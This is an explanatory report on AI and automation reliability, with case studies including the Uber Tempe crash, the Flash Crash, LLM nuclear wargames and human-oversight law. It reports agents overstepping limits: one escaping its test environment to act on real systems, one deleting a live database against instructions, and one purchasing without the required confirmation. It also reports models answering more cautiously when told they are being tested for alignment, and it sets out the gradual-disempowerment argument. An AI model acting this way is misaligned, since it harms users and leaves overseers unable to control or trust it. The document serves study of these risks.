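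Their classification also spreads the blame more widely than an explanation based on a wrong objective. The agent found a way out of the test environment, the checks that should have stopped it failed, it acted on real systems without authorisation, and the people in charge oversaw the environment poorly. A better objective might have kept the agent from looking for a way out, but a properly sealed environment would have contained it whatever its objective.

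### The right objective in unfamiliar conditions

A system with a sensible objective can still fail because the conditions it meets differ from those of its training or testing. This difference is called distribution shift. Training reinforces any pattern that works on the training examples, including patterns that fail under other conditions.

Amodei and colleagues reported that speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy speech, yet are often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. Some of the researchers had seen this in systems they trained. The false confidence causes much of the harm, because users could check the doubtful transcriptions if they knew which ones they were. The researchers worried that a medical system might likewise be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody would review the case.

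Even a simple change in the mix of cases can make a test result misleading. Suppose a bank's software wrongly blocks 0.1% of domestic payments and 2% of foreign ones. In the test, 5% of payments were foreign, so the overall error rate was 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. The bank then expands abroad until half its payments are foreign. The error rate rises to 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2%, or about 1%, although the software hasn't changed.

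The bank could have predicted this by reweighting its test results. If p₀(x) is the share of cases of type x in the test and p\*(x) is their share in use, each test case of type x counts p\*(x)/p₀(x) times. Here each foreign payment would count 0.50/0.05, or ten times. The method assumes that a payment with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as before. That assumption fails if criminals change their habits, and Amodei and colleagues stress that nobody can test it without knowing which new payments are fraudulent. Reweighting also fails for payment types that never appeared in the test, since there is nothing to reweight.

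### Long chains of steps

An agent may handle each step of a task well and still usually fail at the whole task. If each step succeeds with probability r, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing n steps without an error is rⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of no error in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
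|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For a 100-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. That reliability is hard to show by testing.

The formula is too pessimistic if the agent can correct its mistakes. An agent that catches and repairs nine errors in ten cuts its effective error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step, which raises its chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Programming agents can do this when the code comes with automatic tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. It also reported that the programming tasks agents could reliably complete had grown within a year from under 10 minutes of a person's work to about half an hour.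 Newer models manage much longer tasks, which would be difficult if errors accumulated uncorrected.

Errors may also depend on one another. Suppose one task in a hundred contains an ambiguous instruction that spoils every step, while the other 99 go perfectly. Each step is still right 99% of the time, but 99% of tasks succeed instead of 37%.

Dependence between errors has the opposite effect when one system checks another. If two systems each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. If they always err on the same cases, both will be wrong once in 100, and the checker catches none of the errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their error rates underestimates how often they fail together.

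Correction does not help once a step has done permanent damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Unless someone has kept a copy, the data is lost however well the agent performs every other step. A step that could do permanent damage therefore needs a check before the agent takes it.

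### How consistent current models are

Most tests of AI models measure how often a model gets a task right on a single try. A bank or hospital also needs to know whether the model will get the same task right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues measured both for 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front are not steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

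The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants, their average score fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries at a group was enough, so they were able to answer correctly but did not do so reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

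Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. This matters for agents that work from screenshots, scanned forms or camera images, because an agent that misreads a number on a form can reason correctly afterwards and still pay the wrong amount.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to a person. The exam also covers only single questions, not the long tasks agents carry out, where inconsistency has more chances to do harm.

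Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reported that leading models had improved significantly on the exam over six months. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since the researchers chose the questions in May and June because the models of the time got them wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, as agents on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy had risen much more. One of their twelve measures scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in half its runs scores 0, and one that succeeds in 90% scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Consistent failure is easier to plan for, because a company whose agent always fails on handwritten invoices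 can give those to a clerk, whereas it can't know which invoices to reassign if the agent fails on a random tenth of them.

Researchers studying the reliability of AI agents measured how much performance drops when a tool returns an error, a database changes the order of its columns, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". They left harm out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

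Their finding of slow progress dates from early 2026. Google has reported progress on simpler questions, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

### When software should ask a person

If no system is right every time, its designers have to decide when it should stop and ask. Let p be the probability that the system's choice is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a review by a person, including any harm from the delay. Acting alone costs p × L on average, while asking costs c. The system should therefore act alone only if p × L < c, which means p < c/L. If an error costs as much as 200 reviews, the limit is 1/200, or 0.5%. (This assumes a perfect reviewer; one who is wrong with probability q raises the limit to c/L + q.)

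Suppose a review costs the bank $5. If a mistake would cost $1,000, the software should act alone only when the chance of a mistake is below 0.5%. That limit rises to 10% for a wrongly blocked payment, which costs $50, and falls to 0.001% for a $500,000 theft. The same software, equally confident in its answers, should therefore act alone on some payments and ask for a review of others.

The rule saves the most money when the software can identify which of its decisions are more likely to be wrong. For example, if a bank's software decides 10,000 payments with an average error rate of 1%, and each error loses $1,000, the errors cost about $100,000. Reviewing every payment would cost $50,000, or $5 each. If the software can flag 1,000 payments with an error rate of 9.1%, the error rate among the other 9,000 is only 0.1%. Reviewing just the flagged payments costs $5,000, and the nine or so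 errors among the rest cost about $9,000, for a total of about $14,000.

Rabanser and colleagues measure two properties that this calculation depends on. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches results, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* means that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In this example, software that reported 99% confidence in every payment would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not identify the doubtful tenth, so under the rule the bank would have to review every payment.

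Distribution shift makes the estimate of p unreliable, because the estimate is based on earlier cases. Suppose criminals invent a new kind of fraud, and the software estimates a 0.1% chance of error on these payments when the true chance is 5%. Under the rule, the software acts alone, and the expected loss is 5% × $1,000, or $50 per payment, ten times the cost of a review. Lowering the limit from 0.5% to 0.2% would not help, because the 0.1% estimate is still below it. And because the software never sends these payments to a reviewer, the bank may not notice the errors until customers complain.

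One defence is to review a random sample of decisions, regardless of the software's confidence. If the bank checked 100 out of 10,000 payments of the new kind, it would spend $500 and find about five errors, compared with the 0.1 expected from the software's own figures. This works for frequent errors but would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million payments.

An agent may also fail to follow a rule it has been given. According to Rabanser and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without getting the user confirmation it was supposed to get. Pan and colleagues recommend putting such limits in separate software that the agent cannot override. They would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restrict its authority as they would an untrusted account's.

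### The Uber crash in Tempe

A self-driving car in traffic may have to act before there is time for a human to decide. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

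The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
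| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Either stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded a warning and planned to slow gradually |
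| 0.02 | – | Operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where Herzberg had been. Without that record, it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It could have predicted that she would cross if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

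The car then lost another second because Uber had programmed it to delay braking whenever avoiding a collision required very hard or sudden braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber had added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. Afterward, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

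When the one-second delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Because real brakes take a fraction of a second to do so, the car might still have hit her without the delay, but far more slowly than at 39 mph.

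Under the rule above, Uber gave far too little weight to the risk of asking a person. At that speed, the car travelled about 19 metres during a one-second delay, and the operator wasn't ready to respond. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and had looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also lists Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, crossed outside a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the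 crash or reduce its severity.

Although that verdict lists the operator first, the car's failure combined two of the faults described above. Uber's designers rightly wanted the car to avoid collisions, but they put it on roads where people did something the design didn't account for. An early classification error then passed into the predicted path and from there into the driving plan. The system reported no fault during the trip, so nothing in its output would have prompted the operator to look up before the last fifth of a second.

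Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only soften an impact. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At that point the car was more than 70 metres away, and ordinary braking would have stopped it in time. Uber made this estimate for a crash it had already studied in detail, so the estimate cannot show how the new software would handle other situations its designers had not accounted for.

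## How automated decisions interact and escalate

Automated systems that work well alone can cause harm together. They may react to one another faster than people can intervene, or many may make the same mistake at once. A second system may also respond to the first one's output in a way that amplifies its effect and feeds it back to the first. Engineers can miss these problems if they test each system separately.

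### The Flash Crash of May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were down more than 4% for the day as investors worried about European government debt. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered from this second fall almost as quickly. Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the two US market regulators, traced the sudden fall to one large sale and the way other firms' software responded to it (*May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, 2010).

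At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-minis are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

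High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales along with other buyers. Too few longer-term investors wanted the contracts, so the high-frequency traders' programs began selling them to one another. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). Trading volume rose because the same contracts kept changing hands. The selling program's rule tied its sales to volume, so it sold more (CNNMoney, 2010).

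A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can escalate. If 100 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells nine in the next. If each of those nine then changes hands five times, they add 45 trades to the volume, the program sells about four more in response, and the effect fades. If each changes hands 12 times, they add 108 trades, and every round of selling is larger than the last. The firm could not tell from the 9% figure alone whether its rule was safe, because that depended on other firms' software.

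The E-mini lost more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:27 p.m. In *Crash Cart* (2010), the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton described how traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall to other markets. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied soon after trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They also agreed to a trial rule that stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

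The crash was only partly a case of sound systems doing harm together. One program was itself faulty, because it ignored price while selling $4 billion of contracts, and US prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating the same market that day. Chilton concluded that there was no single culprit.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that high-frequency trading firms did not cause the 2010 stock market crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. The paper also reported that the most active of these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Testing their software on an ordinary day would therefore have shown much the same behaviour without the crash.

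### When many institutions make the same mistake

The programs in the Flash Crash followed different rules, but financial authorities now also worry about herding, in which many firms make the same trades at once because their software works alike. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 countries, warned that wide use of the same AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more alike, and so worsen a panic. It also warned about firms' dependence on a few suppliers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised both concerns in April 2025. A supplier's failure could cut off a service to many banks at once, and a flaw in a popular model could lead them all to misjudge the same risk while their systems appear to work normally.

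A formula shows how much safety there is in numbers. Suppose N banks use software to estimate the value of the same office buildings. Each bank's error has variance s², a measure of how widely its errors spread, and the errors of any two banks have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always match. The variance of the banks' average estimate is

s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

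The formula comes from adding the N variances of s² and the N(N − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by N². The table applies it to 100 banks whose individual estimates are typically wrong by 10%.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average | Number of independent banks that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01s² | 1% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.109s² | 3.3% | 9 |
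| 0.5 | 0.505s² | 7.1% | 2 |
| 1 | s² | 10% | 1 |

If the errors in banks' valuations have a correlation of 0.5, averaging across a hundred banks protects against error about as well as averaging across two independent ones. Adding more banks barely helps, because the variance of the average error cannot fall below half that of a single bank's error. A supervisor who sees a hundred institutions reach similar valuations may take their agreement as confirmation, even though most of it comes from a shared model.

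Shared errors also matter to individual applicants. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, all five refuse only one sound applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model and make identical errors, all five refuse one in ten, and those applicants gain nothing by going to another lender.

Banks may still have a good reason to share a model if it is more accurate. Suppose a shared model halves each bank's typical error from 10% to 5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the banks' errors. Each bank's valuations improve, but the average across 100 banks is typically wrong by about 3.6%, compared with 1% for the less accurate independent models. The shared model therefore values individual buildings more accurately but makes it more likely that the whole property market is overvalued.

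Counting suppliers gives only a rough idea of the correlation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, compared eight language models on nuclear policy, and the similarity of their answers depended heavily on the subject. On whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, nearly every answer from every model was no. On how far to escalate a crisis, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly. A single model was not even consistent with itself, giving the same answer five times running to only 43% of the escalation prompts. Two banks with the same model might therefore disagree, and two with different models might make the same mistake. (The benchmark has no agreed correct answers, so it measures similar answers rather than similar errors.)

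### Nuclear crises between language models

If software recommended responses to both sides in a military crisis, it could create a faster and more dangerous version of the feedback in the Flash Crash. Researchers have simulated this by having language models play the opposing governments. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated in some way. The models tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

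Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the opponent's choice. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Twelve games had a deadline, and nine had only a limit of 40 turns. Payne also gave each action at the nuclear level a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

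Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing. After a nuclear action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it made strategic threats | Games in which it reached all-out war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
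|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Testing a model in only one setting can mislead. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Escalation also varied with which models played each other. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a game that lasted 16 turns. However, each of those pairings is a single game, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

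Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of a known end point in a much simpler game. Two models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. Chupilkin ran 80 games in each of four conditions. War broke out in 65% of games when the players did not know how long the game would last, and in every game when they knew it had ten rounds. Adding a third player raised the share from 65% to 81%, while letting two players exchange public messages cut it to 42.5%. Most of the wars began in the first round, so they did not build up through a series of reactions.

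In Payne's war game, accidents happened 46 times and could only make an action more severe. They turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out war, which only Gemini chose deliberately. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne included accidents in the totals for each model's behaviour. In the press, Jacobs wrongly reported in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that the models had chosen the unintended escalations, which the game's rules had imposed.

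The results of Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, from August 2026, are less alarming. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The answers also varied widely with the country receiving the advice. The models chose a threat or a strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

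Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games contained an average of about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of such games would include it at least once. A chance of about 9% per decision would bring that figure to 95%. Payne's models were still several times more likely per decision to use nuclear weapons than those in the benchmark, but the difference is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

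The language of the instructions can change a model's choice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a contest with a country that could not retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When only a launch could avoid defeat, using Japanese made little difference, and the model launched in 90% of runs.

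The language the model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the prompt. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet to reason in Japanese, and the launch rate fell from 93% to 37%. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language. An army that tests a model only in English may therefore learn little about how an ally's copy will behave in another language.

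### Whether the models are only playing a game

GPT-5.2 took part in all three nuclear studies. It launched nuclear weapons in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, but chose to use them in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. Touchent had told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and had made victory certain for any model that launched. This supports the objection that models treat such crises as games and escalate because the rules reward it.

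Touchent presented the task as a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players on both sides found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the organisers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

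*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. Published work on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations, which may both be partly right.

Models also respond more cautiously when told that their values are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Other framings can increase escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland,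 in which eight models escalated in 10.7% of cases at first and in 28.6% when the scenario emphasised coercion. A simulation can therefore overstate or understate how readily a model would escalate in use.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the headline percentages as forecasts, but it doesn't make the models trustworthy. A model advising a real military would also have an objective, an opponent and often a deadline. Its instructions could look much like those for an exercise, so it could not reliably distinguish a real crisis from a simulated one. If it responded to a real crisis as though it were a game, its advice could be as reckless as any in the simulations.

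### Handing over decisions by degrees

Governments and companies could also lose control without a crash, a crisis or a malfunctioning system. The argument is that competition leads them to automate one decision after another until they can no longer take the decisions back. AI safety researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and experts disagree widely about whether it could end in catastrophe.

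The argument assumes that each institution gains by automating, whatever its rivals do. Suppose two banks each earn $10 million a year while their staff review large payments. If one bank drops the reviews, it earns $12 million because it is faster, and its rival earns $6 million. If both drop them, errors spread between the banks and each earns $8 million. Each bank earns more by dropping the reviews, whatever the other does, so both drop them and each earns $2 million less than if both had kept them.

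High-frequency trading shows that speed can create this kind of pressure. Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton, told Jacobs that extremely short timelines could also give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back, even though Payne's rules rewarded force, and it lost every game against its rivals. But the trap arises only if the bank that automates passes enough of the cost of its errors on to others. If it had to pay for them all, it might keep the reviews. Plumb's survey of changes to live software suggested that some companies hold back.

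The argument also assumes that the steps are too small for anyone to consider where they lead. The evidence for this is fairly good. Users of Claude Code tend to stop approving each action as they gain experience, and most managers in the Help Net Security survey had dropped some approvals within a year. These changes can happen without a board voting on how much control the company should give up. Small steps can be easier to reverse than large ones, though, and a company that changes one process at a time can learn from its mistakes.

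The argument also assumes that no authority will stop the process. A regulator could do so by requiring both banks to keep the reviews. Rivals can also make similar commitments when the danger is obvious. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have promised, in varying terms, to keep people in charge of any decision to use them. But those promises still allow AI to write the assessments and choose the options that a leader sees, and a leader with only a few minutes to pick from those options would still formally be making the decision.

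The premise with the least evidence is that institutions will be unable to take decisions back from machines. Trained staff leave, those who remain get less practice, and other systems come to depend on instant answers. Yet after the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades and introduced new trading halts. They regained some control over extreme price movements without returning to trading by hand. Supporters of the argument can reply that it holds even if taking decisions back is possible, as long as no single institution can do so without falling too far behind rivals that stay automated.

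A bank could test how much it depends on its payment software by switching the software off for a day and having staff do the work. If they cannot keep up, the bank would need time to hire and train people before humans could make its payment decisions again, even if its directors never meant to hand those decisions to software.

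## What human oversight can and cannot catch

A common response to the failures of automated systems is to have a person approve their decisions, or monitor them and intervene when needed. This helps only if the overseer notices mistakes in time to correct them and leaves correct decisions alone. Experiments suggest that people often do neither very well, and that a well-meaning overseer can make a good system's results worse.

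### What an overseer needs

Suppose a bank has a clerk check every payment its software flags for blocking. The clerk needs information, preferably including something the software did not have, such as the customer's answers in a phone call. The clerk also needs time. If 600 payments arrive in an eight-hour shift, each gets 48 seconds. The clerk must also have enough skill to recognise fraud without the software's help, and the authority to release a flagged payment.

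The clerk also needs a reason to disagree with the software. If managers blame the clerk for every fraud that gets through but never hear from the honest customers left waiting, the clerk is safest agreeing with it.

People can easily catch some errors by checking them against independent evidence. The officer in Wood and Rebera's example could correct the image-recognition program because the footage showed that the person was unarmed. But a clerk who sees only the software's misleading data will probably make the same mistake, and nobody can review a high-frequency trade before it happens.

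A driver who relies on a car's warnings has no protection against hazards the car has not detected. According to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), US regulators were examining nine crashes in which Tesla's software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions. The cameras had not detected the hazards, so the software could not warn of them. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

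### Meaningful human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had defined the term in detail. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions that any system must meet.

*Tracking* means that the system reliably responds to the human reasons that matter in a situation and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its usual pictures, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

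*Tracing* means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. That person need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but responsibility for the crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

For a machine to be under meaningful human control, one person must understand both its limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even if everyone means well.

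On this account, being in the loop is neither sufficient nor always necessary for control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. If a vehicle handles pedestrians badly, a city that is not in the loop could still help keep it under control by giving it a separate lane. Control also does not make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it.

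### A driver supervising a car

*Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) applied both conditions to three crashes. One was the Uber crash in Tempe. The other two involved Teslas on Autopilot. In Florida in 2016, one hit a lorry's trailer, killing the Tesla's driver, and in California in 2018, another hit a parked police car. Each driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, and none reacted in time.

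Calvert and colleagues judged that all three cars failed the tracking condition. People want a car to brake or swerve before it hits something, and these cars did not. A single crash is weak evidence of such a failure, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only sufficient responsiveness, and even a well-controlled car may crash occasionally. The Tempe crash is stronger evidence because Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so the car would probably have misjudged others who did the same.

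The tracing condition failed in much the same way as in the weapon example. The drivers could be expected to know that people might blame them for a crash, but they probably did not realise how badly people monitor a machine that seems to be coping. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers who only monitored became less aware of the road and struggled to take over in emergencies. The manufacturers knew their cars' limits, since they told drivers to stay attentive, but many companies also used such warnings to shield themselves from blame. (The evidence about designers is indirect, because the researchers inferred their attitude from the companies' disclaimers.)

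The drivers arguably should have paid attention, as the NTSB's verdict on Tempe suggests, and it is reasonable to ask operators to try. But that does not justify designing a car that is safe only if they stay attentive for hours at a time.

Drivers cannot rely on their own sense of safety. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. The users described feeling safe 54 times, and in 13 of those cases the car had not braked, accelerated or changed lanes as they expected. Some felt safe because they were ready to take over, including one who kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. In all 37 descriptions of feeling unsafe, the car had not done what the driver wanted. Discomfort is therefore a useful warning, but a driver who feels safe may be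 making up for the car's failures.

Meaningful human control can be a useful standard even if partly automated cars generally fail its two conditions. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) treats it as a principle to guide design rather than an end state. A manufacturer can then use it to compare two designs, for instance by asking which one requires the driver to notice less without help.

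### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
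- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Together, the two articles cover information, skill and authority. Neither mentions time or a reason to disagree, although a court might read "support" to include them.

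These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

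Regulators could use the extra time to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define effective oversight, or how well an overseer must understand a system. A company could show that it has trained its staff on automation bias without showing that they catch more errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the law's focus on providers, because the bias depends partly on the work setting. For example, a provider cannot stop a bank from giving its clerk 48 seconds per payment.

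Article 14 warns overseers about accepting wrong outputs but not about rejecting correct ones. When a system is accurate, rejecting its correct outputs can do more damage than accepting its wrong ones.

### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

Whether a reviewer improves accuracy depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Assume that each decision has only two possible outcomes, such as blocking or allowing a payment, so that overriding a wrong decision puts it right. The errors the reviewer misses and the new ones the reviewer creates then add up to

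final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

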